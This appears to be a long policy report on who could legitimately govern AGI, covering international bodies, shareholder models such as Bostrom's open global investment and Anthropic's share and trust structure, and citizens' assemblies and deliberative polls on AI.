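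The United States holds that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, as long as miners show reasonable regard for other states. Most of the Authority's members who spoke in July called unilateral mining a breach of international law. In *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, Alberts and Alegría found that companies had applied for or received American rights to an area of one Pacific zone about half the size of the area the Authority has designated there. Some of the claims overlap with areas that the Authority reserves to benefit developing countries.

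No company has yet mined the international seabed commercially. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency in charge, has certified one exploration application from The Metals Company's subsidiary, and conservation groups sued over the certification in September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). NOAA expects to decide by mid-December on an application that also covers commercial mining, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Approval at this stage would only send that application to an environmental review, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026).

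The Authority has responded slowly. It opened an inquiry into whether the company's other subsidiaries were keeping to their contracts, and two of them took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In July the tribunal told the Authority to explain its procedure and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. The Assembly then discussed asking the tribunal for an opinion on mining outside the treaty but could not agree.

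The United States did not remain a member, even though it had a reserved seat. In July the members elected Italy to the Council on the understanding that it will give up its place if the United States joins. A country that can get what it wants alone has little reason to accept one vote among 36, even if its group has a strong veto, and the same would be true of a country that could build AGI alone.

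The members have other means of pressure, because a mining company needs ports, refineries and customers. PJ Media reports that The Metals Company is looking to use existing processing plants overseas, and governments could refuse to let those plants accept the metal. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an environmental group, told the Assembly that members should also stop their own citizens and companies from taking part. Members of an AGI body could similarly deny a defector chipmaking equipment. These measures depend on the members acting together, and in the seabed dispute they have not yet agreed even on a question to put to the court.

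### Who has a seat when states discuss AI?

No international body has comparable authority over AI. The three main processes of 2026 differ greatly in who takes part.

| Process | Who has a seat | What the participants can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Publish assessments |
| UN Global Dialogue | Every government, with companies, academics and campaigners also taking part | Discuss policy and make recommendations |
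| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Warn each other of incidents and compare testing methods |

The UN selected the members of its scientific panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates, according to a UN press release carried by EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The members come from every region, but they don't speak for their governments or anyone else. Their preliminary report appeared on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the central difficulty is that governments need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) explains that the panel is meant to supply evidence and the UN Global Dialogue to turn it into direction for policymakers.

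The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN describes it as giving every government an equal seat, and developing countries are full participants rather than observers. The meeting ended with a call for an inclusive and beneficial system of global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Powerful countries have given up little so far by accepting equal seats, because the participants cannot order any government or company to do anything.

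The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions in the consultations before the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves, while most other groups put safety first. The organisations and individuals who wrote in were volunteers, so their priorities might not match the public's either, but a meeting of governments alone would have produced a different agenda. Poorer governments have a good reason to prioritise capacity-building. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the Dialogue, said that the leading developers are concentrated in two countries and that developing countries fear they may never catch up, according to allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*.

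After a summit in September, the United States and China also agreed to set up their own regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

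The American and Chinese governments rule about 21% of the world's people, and only the American one faces competitive elections. But they can pass laws that bind nearly all the leading developers, so an agreement between them could change what companies build, while a unanimous resolution by the other 191 UN members might not. Neither government has shown much interest in being bound by the rest. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Görgen complains that most governments are also missing from the meetings in which Washington and the AI companies decide who will have authority over the models.

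The most concrete result so far is a reported agreement between Trump and Xi that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. Bessent described it on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such a promise would benefit people far beyond the two countries if both sides kept it. But VOA reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks, so other governments have no text they can use to judge either side's actions.

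## Could AI companies and their shareholders represent people better?

People who have no vote in an AGI project could still own part of it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes a model in which one or more companies build AGI, people anywhere in the world can buy their shares, and the host country's government regulates the companies but promises not to seize them. The world already roughly resembles this model. Bostrom offers it mainly as an option to compare with national and international projects, and he intends it for the years before full superintelligence, after which governance may need to change completely.

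### How open global investment would work

Bostrom's main example is a single American company with three classes of shares. All three earn profits, but a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A shares. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, which would give governments a reason to sign it, and founders might receive Class C shares. These vote counts are only illustrative, but voting power could differ greatly from ownership. If 90 of every 100 shares were Class A, nine were Class B and one was Class C, the Class C share would carry about 85% of the votes.

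Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rival powers, could buy shares, up to perhaps 20% per country. Bostrom also hopes that charities with a duty to benefit everyone would own a significant part.

The host government could set safety standards, ban a dangerous product or halt development. In return it would commit not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom suggests several ways to make this promise credible:

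- Political leaders could repeat it regularly and write it into laws and treaties.
- The company could keep some of its data centres and model weights in other countries.
- The data centres could run only while they receive signed messages from enough countries. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed four messages, any six countries could stop them by staying silent.

Bostrom also relies on shareholders' self-interest. Politicians and business leaders who owned shares would lose money if the government seized the company, so they would resist a seizure. Multinationals do something similar when they build expensive infrastructure in unstable countries and bring in prominent local families as co-investors. He thinks established property law may be more reliable and quicker to use than a new treaty.

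### Is it fairer than a national project?

Bostrom argues that a company open to the world's investors would be more equal than an American government project, even if every American had the same influence over that project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

To calculate it, line up everyone in the world from the smallest stake to the largest, and plot the share of the total that the people up to each point hold between them. If B is the area under this curve, the coefficient is

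G = 1 − 2B.

Suppose a fraction p of the world's people own the project equally and everyone else owns nothing. The curve stays at zero until it reaches the owners, then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with base p and height 1, so B = p/2 and

G = 1 − p.

Bostrom's figure of 0.96 is correct, since Americans are 4.2% of the world's people and 1 − 0.042 = 0.958. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership.

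The same formula gives a coefficient of 0.91 for the nine founding countries in Forethought's plan, which have about 9.3% of the world's people, if their citizens had equal stakes. That is in the middle of Bostrom's range for stocks, so his argument works against a purely American project but not against a coalition of this size. The table adds other cases and the share that the top 1% of the world's people would hold.

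| Who has a stake | Gini coefficient | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans equally | 0.96 | 24% |
| The world's stockholders, in proportion to what they own now | 0.90–0.92 | About half |
| All citizens of the nine founding countries equally | 0.91 | 11% |
| The nine countries, in proportion to their votes in Forethought's plan before any shares are sold | 0.94 | 18% |
| The same countries, with the plan's 10% of profits going equally to everyone else | 0.83 | 17% |
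| All citizens of countries that V-Dem rates as democracies equally | 0.74 | 4% |

The second measure reverses Bostrom's ranking. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably at least as much of its stock, whereas the top 1% could hold no more than 24% of a project that Americans owned equally. Someone who worries mainly about a few people taking over should care more about this measure than about the Gini coefficient. The table also shows that a small payment to everyone can do more for equality than adding several rich countries as owners, though it gives recipients no control.

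Bostrom's estimate for stocks is also uncertain. Nobody has measured the figure directly, so he starts from the coefficient for wealth, 0.889, and raises it a little because stocks are more concentrated. In the United States, the top 1% own 54% of public company shares but about 35% of all wealth. If the top 1% of the world's people owned half of all stock and the next 9% split the other half equally, the coefficient would be 0.94. If only the next 5% split the other half, it would be 0.96, the same as for the American project.

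The table's rows for countries all assume that citizens have equal influence over their governments. Bostrom calls this assumption optimistic, and evidence on whose wishes become policy in the United States supports him. A president who ignored Congress could make control much more unequal in practice than any row of the table shows.

### What shareholders cannot represent

A shareholder who invests $100,000 gets a thousand times as many votes as one who invests $100, and people with no savings get none. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but replies that they would probably have even less over an American government project or a privately held company. Their governments, charities or religious organisations could also buy shares for them and decide democratically how to vote. In many cases, people would then be relying on governments to represent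 them again, and the poorest governments can afford the fewest shares.

Taxes on the company's profits could benefit people who own no shares. But most of the tax would go to the country where the company is incorporated, as Bostrom notes, so other countries might prefer a project like Intelsat in which the United States does not tax their share.

Even people who own stock often do not vote it, because many invest through funds whose managers vote for them. Research from 2017 that Bostrom cites found that three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together cast about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Bostrom compares this to representative democracy, in which citizens also delegate their decisions. However, most savers choose a fund for its returns and fees, and few ever find out how its manager votes. A manager can therefore keep their money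 for decades while voting against their wishes on AI.

The host government might also break its promise. Bostrom himself thinks an AGI company would be more exposed to this than a defence contractor such as Lockheed Martin, which protects itself partly by employing people in many politicians' districts. An AGI company would employ few people, earn enormous profits and perhaps take the blame for mass unemployment. Governments also respect investors' property partly because they will need investment later, and a government that gained a decisive advantage by seizing AGI might no longer need it.

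One commenter on the paper argued that Donald Trump's presidency had already made American guarantees worthless to other governments. Bostrom replied that foreigners still buy American assets, so they may trust American property law more than other American promises. The commenter answered that he buys them without any such trust, because he cannot afford to miss the gains.

Bostrom also argued in the discussion that his model gives two parties a veto, since both the company and the host government must approve an AGI's actions. In a government project, only one party has a veto. If each party had an independent 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse, the chance that both agreed would be 1%. But a company that sells to the government and a government that depends on the company share some motives. Bostrom expects that if AI advances very quickly, ordinary regulation will be too slow, and officials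 may have to work inside the company or become its partners. The two vetoes would then be much less independent.

Another commenter, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objected that the people who had raised the risk of catastrophe would receive a fortune and extra influence over the future. Bostrom answered that society should be reluctant to punish people retroactively for following the rules, but that governments could tax gains above, say, a trillion dollars at higher rates. A different commenter feared that the temporary arrangement would become permanent, because the owners of the most valuable company in history could block any later reform. Bostrom's paper has no safeguard against this. He hopes decision-makers will by then have superintelligent advisers, but those advisers might work for the company.

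### What happened when Anthropic sold shares

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 is a useful test of how much influence a public sale gives ordinary investors. The company set aside up to 20% of the offering for them (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on sale, and bankers gave priority to existing backers (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*). Six technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of stock privately (The Tech Portal, 2026, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*). People who had to wait for trading to open paid about a third more than the offer price.

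The offering was about 13% of the Class A shares, which together carry just under half of the general shareholder vote. Ordinary investors' part of the offering therefore carried at most about 1.3% of the vote. The seven founders each have 1.6% of the vote through their own holdings, according to Financial Express. With their special share, they have about 61% together. If the Class A shares were spread around the world as evenly as Bostrom estimates stocks are, the special share alone would raise the Gini coefficient for votes from 0.91 to about 0.96. Even that understates the founders' control, because a bare majority wins every general vote.

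Bostrom anticipated such an arrangement, suggesting that special share classes might persuade founders to list their companies by letting them keep control. But these share classes also remove much of the influence that open investment was meant to give everyone else.

Public investors get a share of the profits, and Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and 80% of their shares were worth about $110 billion at the offer price. Those gifts could help far more people than the stock market does, but the donors choose who receives them.

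### Who can overrule the people in charge?

The companies claim to act for people who own no shares. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning it must put humanity's interests first. It also promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI, it would help that rival instead of racing it. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

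Humanity has no practical way to enforce these commitments. Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance profit against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But only shareholders can sue over that balance, and in a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Bostrom points out that foreign governments could sue, but they would have to invest first. The effective checks come from people inside each structure, who can remove or overrule one another.

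| Position | Who chooses the holder | Who can remove or overrule the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive | The board | A majority of the seven directors |
| Three Anthropic directors | Shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority | The same shareholders |
| Three other Anthropic directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust |
| Anthropic's seventh director | The trust, if the board's nominating committee agrees | The trust, if the committee agrees |
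| Anthropic's trustees | The existing trustees | The founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| OpenAI's directors | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | The foundation |
| The foundation's directors | The foundation's own board | The same board, under the supervision of state attorneys general |

On paper, Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the seven directors, but it needs the nominating committee's consent to replace one of them, the seventh director. HeadTopics reports that the founders will probably control that committee, and according to a Reuters report in The Standard, Anthropic is giving a seat on it to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. If the trust wanted to dismiss her brother Dario as chief executive, it would need the votes of four directors, because it cannot dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The trust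 has only three directors of its own, and if the seventh sided with the founders, it could not replace that director on its own. The founders can also control only three seats by themselves, so they need the seventh director's vote too.

Before the flotation, the trust was even weaker. In early October one of its four seats was vacant, leaving three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check all the ways somebody could change or dissolve it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that in 2023 a supermajority of shareholders could amend the agreement without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's prospectus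 that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together, and that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the seven founders decides how to vote their special share, whereas Elon Musk alone has most of the power at SpaceX. If each founder had an independent 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse, the chance that four or more agreed would be about 0.3%. But two of them are siblings, and all seven left OpenAI together, so their judgements are unlikely to be independent. The trustees are the better check, as long as their powers last, because they come from more varied backgrounds and have no financial stake.

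OpenAI's foundation has a stronger legal position. Stokel-Walker reports that it can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, although it owns only 26% of the shares. In September 2026 the foundation added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board, and he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. But the foundation has a large financial interest in the company's success. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year. It received its present stake only that October, so its 2025 grants are a poor guide to later ones.

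The protections could also weaken if they become expensive. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a stock market listing, the company might ask the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement with it. Investors do not expect OpenAI to list before 2027, so nobody yet knows what investors will demand.

### Do promises to humanity hold up under pressure?

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is closer to a promise of restraint than a claim to represent anyone. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should refuse to help any group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. This would be a valuable protection if it worked. But Anthropic writes the text, with occasional public consultation, and can change it or retrain Claude.

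On the day Anthropic went public, Dario Amodei promised that it would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company does not plan to slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if its AI does not learn to improve itself. Anthropic also has to pay $69.8 billion for purchases and leases within a year, according to The Tech Portal. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford a pause, but a long one would be very expensive.

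Anthropic has shown more independence from the government. It clashed with the Pentagon earlier in 2026 over military use of its models, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and in August a federal court ruled this unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The case supports Bostrom's view that a private company can resist its host government and that courts will sometimes protect it. It doesn't show that a company could resist a president who ignored the courts, or that it would choose to resist if the government offered it a better deal.

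### Amodei's answer and the question of consent

In September 2026 a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he might give it to "the right combination of governments". He worried that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He suggested oversight or joint governance by several democratically elected governments, but was not sure about handing the company over. He expected this to take years.

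Amodei's reasoning matches the case for sharing control among several parties, and the danger from a single government is real. But his answer also suits him, since Anthropic's founders remain in control until several governments agree. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who quotes the exchange in his newsletter Obsolete, notes that Amodei has also written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" could arrive as soon as 2027. If both of Amodei's estimates are right, joint governance will come too late. Amodei argues similarly about Claude's constitution. He would like representative governments to contribute to it eventually, but thinks legislatures are too slow to do so now.

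Lovely's main objection, made in November 2026, is that nobody voted to build AGI. Amodei had just insisted that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Lovely replied that any such process would have to start by deciding whether to build AGI, as Lazar and Pascal also demand. He also asked whether any public would vote for a technology meant to replace its labour, or for AI that improves itself. Jack Clark, one of Amodei's co-founders, has called capitalism based on economies of scale "by nature, anti-democratic".

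Lovely is confident that people would vote no, but the American polls showing support for caution do not show how many people want a ban and how many want only a delay. His claim that no vote has taken place is better supported, because it is true however people would have voted.

Defenders of the companies could answer that voters rarely approve new technologies in advance, and that elected governments could have stopped AGI development but chose not to. Their choice is some evidence of consent in countries with free elections. That evidence is weaker when the companies' investors pay for political campaigns against regulation, and it doesn't show that people in other countries consent. Amodei could also say that if Anthropic stopped, its rivals would continue. This may be a good reason for Anthropic to keep going, but it doesn't show that anyone agreed.

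Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to governments having a say in its use. The comparison shows how strange the AI companies' position is. But the government that built the bomb kept it secret from its voters, so moving AGI from a company to a state would not by itself secure the consent Lovely wants.

Selling shares to the public would not make AI companies represent people better. People who oppose AGI would have to buy stock to vote against it. They could avoid funding the company by buying from other investors, but at Anthropic they would lose a general shareholder vote even if they owned every Class A share.

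## Could citizens chosen by lot represent people better?

Unlike a sale of shares, a lottery gives a person with no savings the same chance of a seat as a billionaire. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly to help decide how fast frontier AI develops. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI developers and national governments. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale who helps design such assemblies, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs.

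### Why a slowdown might need a witness

Landemore and Tang describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. Companies and officials defend the domestic race by saying that China will win if America slows down, so ending the international race would remove their main argument against binding rules.

Landemore and Tang compare AI races to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. The usual comparison is to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only if he expects somebody else to. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country gains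 by racing on alone.

Some invented payoffs for one developer make the difference clearer.

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is therefore better if p is more than two thirds. If the 3 is changed to a 5, racing alone beats a shared slowdown. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better even if each side trusts the other to slow down.

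The proposal therefore depends on how much a lead is worth. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more, because the lead would be temporary and might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that expects the first AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, and trusts its own scientists to align it, could reasonably value the lead more highly.

Even in a stag hunt, the players need to be very sure of one another. Suppose five developers face the payoffs above, one defection spoils the slowdown for everybody, and each developer is 90% sure that any given one of the others will hold back. The chance that all four others hold back is 0.9⁴, or 66%, which is slightly too low to justify holding back, so everyone races.

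Landemore and Tang conclude that developers need verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the same kind of access to their systems as employees have, so verification has begun. But the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, which will do little to reassure rival companies and even less to reassure rival governments. An assembly that belongs to no company or state might reassure them.

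Ordinary citizens cannot inspect a training run, so they would depend on evaluators for the facts. They could decide how much risk is acceptable and say publicly whether developers had stayed within that limit. This would reassure Washington and Beijing only if both believed the assembly members were free to speak. An assembly of 100 people chosen in proportion to population would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. Beijing could put pressure on the Chinese members, and Washington could dismiss a body in which Americans had so few seats.

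The United States has already objected to much weaker institutions. In February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the UN's scientific panel on AI, which only writes assessments. Its representative called the panel and the UN's Global Dialogue a "significant overreach", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2.

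### How accurate is a lottery?

If organisers draw n people at random, and a share p of the population holds some view, then in 95% of draws the share of members who hold it will be within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p. This margin of error is largest when opinion is evenly split. The size of the population hardly matters, so 1,000 people can represent the world about as accurately as they can represent Belgium.

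| Members | Margin of error | Chance that most members oppose a policy that 55% of people support | People per seat in a world assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 13% | 82 million |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | Less than 0.1% | 8.2 million |

Tang says that assemblies of 1,000 and 10,000 people tend to reach the same conclusions, so a larger assembly adds little accuracy. But it includes more people from small groups. Only 19 countries have enough people for a whole seat in an assembly of 100, and an assembly of 1,000 would have about three Australians, too few to show what Australians think.

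Organisers usually stratify the draw, fixing the number of seats for each region, sex, age group or level of education and drawing lots within each. Suppose half the population lives in cities, where 80% favour a policy, and half in the countryside, where 20% do. An assembly of 100 with exactly 50 people from each has a margin of error of 7.8 points, compared with 9.8 without stratification, because neither group can be over-represented by chance.

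The larger problem is that most people decline. Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households in 2019, and 1,748 people volunteered for 110 places. If opinion on a pause in AI development were evenly split, but 6% of supporters and 3% of opponents accepted an invitation, two thirds of the volunteers would favour a pause, however many people were invited. Climate Assembly UK therefore also set quotas for how worried members were about climate change. An AI assembly could set quotas for attitudes to AI, but it could not correct for every difference between those who accept and those who refuse, such as how much they trust officials.

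Pay, childcare and interpreters help poorer people accept invitations to a citizens' assembly. A world assembly would also need people's addresses, but many countries have no reliable register of them, and stateless people may not be on any register. Some governments would not allow a draw free of interference.

### What have assemblies achieved?

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies and similar bodies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI Governance*. Almost all of them dealt with local or national questions.

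The closest precedent for a world assembly is the Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis, which met online in late 2021. There was no register of the world's population to draw from, so the organisers chose 100 points on a map at random, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen. Local organisations near each point recruited several candidates, 675 in all, and a second lottery picked 100 who matched the world's population by sex, age, region, education and attitude to climate change. The members deliberated for 68 hours, and local hosts helped those who had no computer or spoke none of the main languages.

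The Global Assembly's members presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November. It had little visible effect on the negotiations, since no government had promised to respond. The assembly showed that a lottery can reach villages in dozens of countries and that members can discuss a hard subject across languages, but it did not show that governments will listen to them.

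Assemblies have had more influence when a government committed in advance to act on their work. Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, the government called a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to pass on the proposals of the Citizens' Convention on Climate "without a filter". Its 150 members met for seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of choosing overseers of AGI by lot, claims that more than 60% of the proposals are now policy. That figure must include weakened versions, because in 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

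#### Assemblies on AI

In 2024, Taiwan held one of the most influential assemblies on AI, after scammers had flooded social media with deepfake advertisements. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask for ideas, and 447 people, selected to match the population, then deliberated online in groups of ten. Tang, the minister responsible, explains that AI only facilitated the discussion, and that members had to persuade the other nine people at their table before an idea could go further. That summer, parliament passed a law requiring platforms to check who was paying for advertisements. The assembly had unusual advantages, because nearly everyone wanted the scams stopped and the minister who convened it could draft the law.

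*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that in the United States, Utah and Snohomish, Washington, have run local exercises on AI. A European Union panel on democratic resilience, which also discussed AI, finished in November 2026. About 150 people from all 27 member states made 23 recommendations. The European Commission says these will "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, so it remains free to reject all of them.

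A world assembly on AI is still a plan. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) sketched several designs, including one that combines a core assembly chosen by lot with assemblies that communities organise themselves. In March 2025, Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* described a new Global Citizens' Assembly, but its first subject was to be climate change.

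Davies, Field Reid and colleagues (2026), in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, called for a permanent link between public deliberation and the diplomats when the UN's Global Dialogue on AI opened in July 2026. They propose a "docking point" that would carry communities' conclusions to the Dialogue and bring answers back, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). In September the campaign behind the proposal, Citizens' Track on AI, was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, which is slow if Amodei's estimate of 2027 is right.

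### Deliberative polls and global surveys

A deliberative poll measures how opinions change when people learn more. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating, so the organisers can tell whether the discussion or the news changed people's minds. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, the participants do not have to agree on recommendations.

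The Stanford political scientist James Fishkin developed the method, and his laboratory has run several such polls for Meta. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that two later forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each had more than 1,000 participants, who considered questions such as whether chatbots should disclose that they are AI. Rose, who worked on governance and policy at Meta, says the programme has since grown into a consortium of several companies. The forums show that thousands of strangers can deliberate online, but Meta chose the subjects and kept the right to ignore the results.

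The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs a series of surveys called Global Dialogues. Each survey asks about 1,000 people across some 70 countries what they hope for and fear from AI. The surveys are cheap enough to repeat every few months, so they can track opinion as the technology changes. But the respondents come from online panels, which leave out most people without internet access, and they answer without hearing evidence or arguing with one another.

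### What did companies do with the public's answers?

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They selected the participants to match the adult population by age, sex, income and region. The participants wrote more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. Anthropic's researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and used it to train a small model. About half of this constitution's content overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution.

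This model did as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and it showed less bias on nine social characteristics, including disability. Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. The test is encouraging, but it compared two research models on one benchmark of stereotypes. Because the researchers kept only statements with broad support, the exercise couldn't settle a real disagreement. For example, participants split on whether the AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, and the researchers included neither view.

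The effect on the products people use was small. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle, on respecting the rights of disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the much longer constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from Claude and a handful of outside experts. Anthropic had by then shown that it could reach far more people. In one week of 2025, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they wanted from it. The formula above gives a margin of error of 0.3 points for a sample that large, but the figure is meaningless because everyone in the sample had chosen to use Claude and then to answer.

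In 2023 OpenAI gave grants to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and found that their rankings mostly agreed with its model specification. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some of the specification's wording, postponed other changes and rejected a few. For example, many participants would have allowed political messages tailored to particular groups, but OpenAI kept its ban on them because it feared mass persuasion.

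OpenAI may well have been right about that. The decision also shows that when the company and the public disagree in these exercises, the company decides which of them is wrong.

#### Is this market research?

In Obsolete, Garrison Lovely calls such input "dressed up 'market research'". Companies decide whether and how to use it, and they never ask people whether to build AGI at all. The political scientist Henry Farrell had already complained in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a post in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, that OpenAI's early plans were non-binding unless OpenAI chose otherwise.

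Market research can still help people. A company that learns its chatbot is unfair to disabled users may fix it, and the 2025 survey did change OpenAI's text. Participants also saw their answers compared publicly with the company's rules, which is more than most customers get. But Lovely's charge is right about power, because none of the companies gave the public a decision that the company could not reverse. A company that wants to race can consult people about how its chatbot should behave without slowing down.

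A company could answer him by letting a panel chosen by lot write the questions, or by promising in its charter to follow the panel's decisions on some of them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sets out a scale of "democracy levels" that could help outsiders judge how much control a developer has handed over.

### Can AI help people to deliberate?

Assemblies are small partly because somebody has to moderate every discussion and combine what people say. In a 2024 study with more than 5,000 people in Britain, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could do this. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements for the group, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used those rankings in a simulated election to choose one. Members then criticised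 the winning statement, and the language model revised it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. The researchers repeated the procedure with about 200 people selected to match the British population and got similar results. However, the human mediators were other participants, not professionals, and participants never spoke to one another. The system also did not check whether participants' opinions rested on facts.

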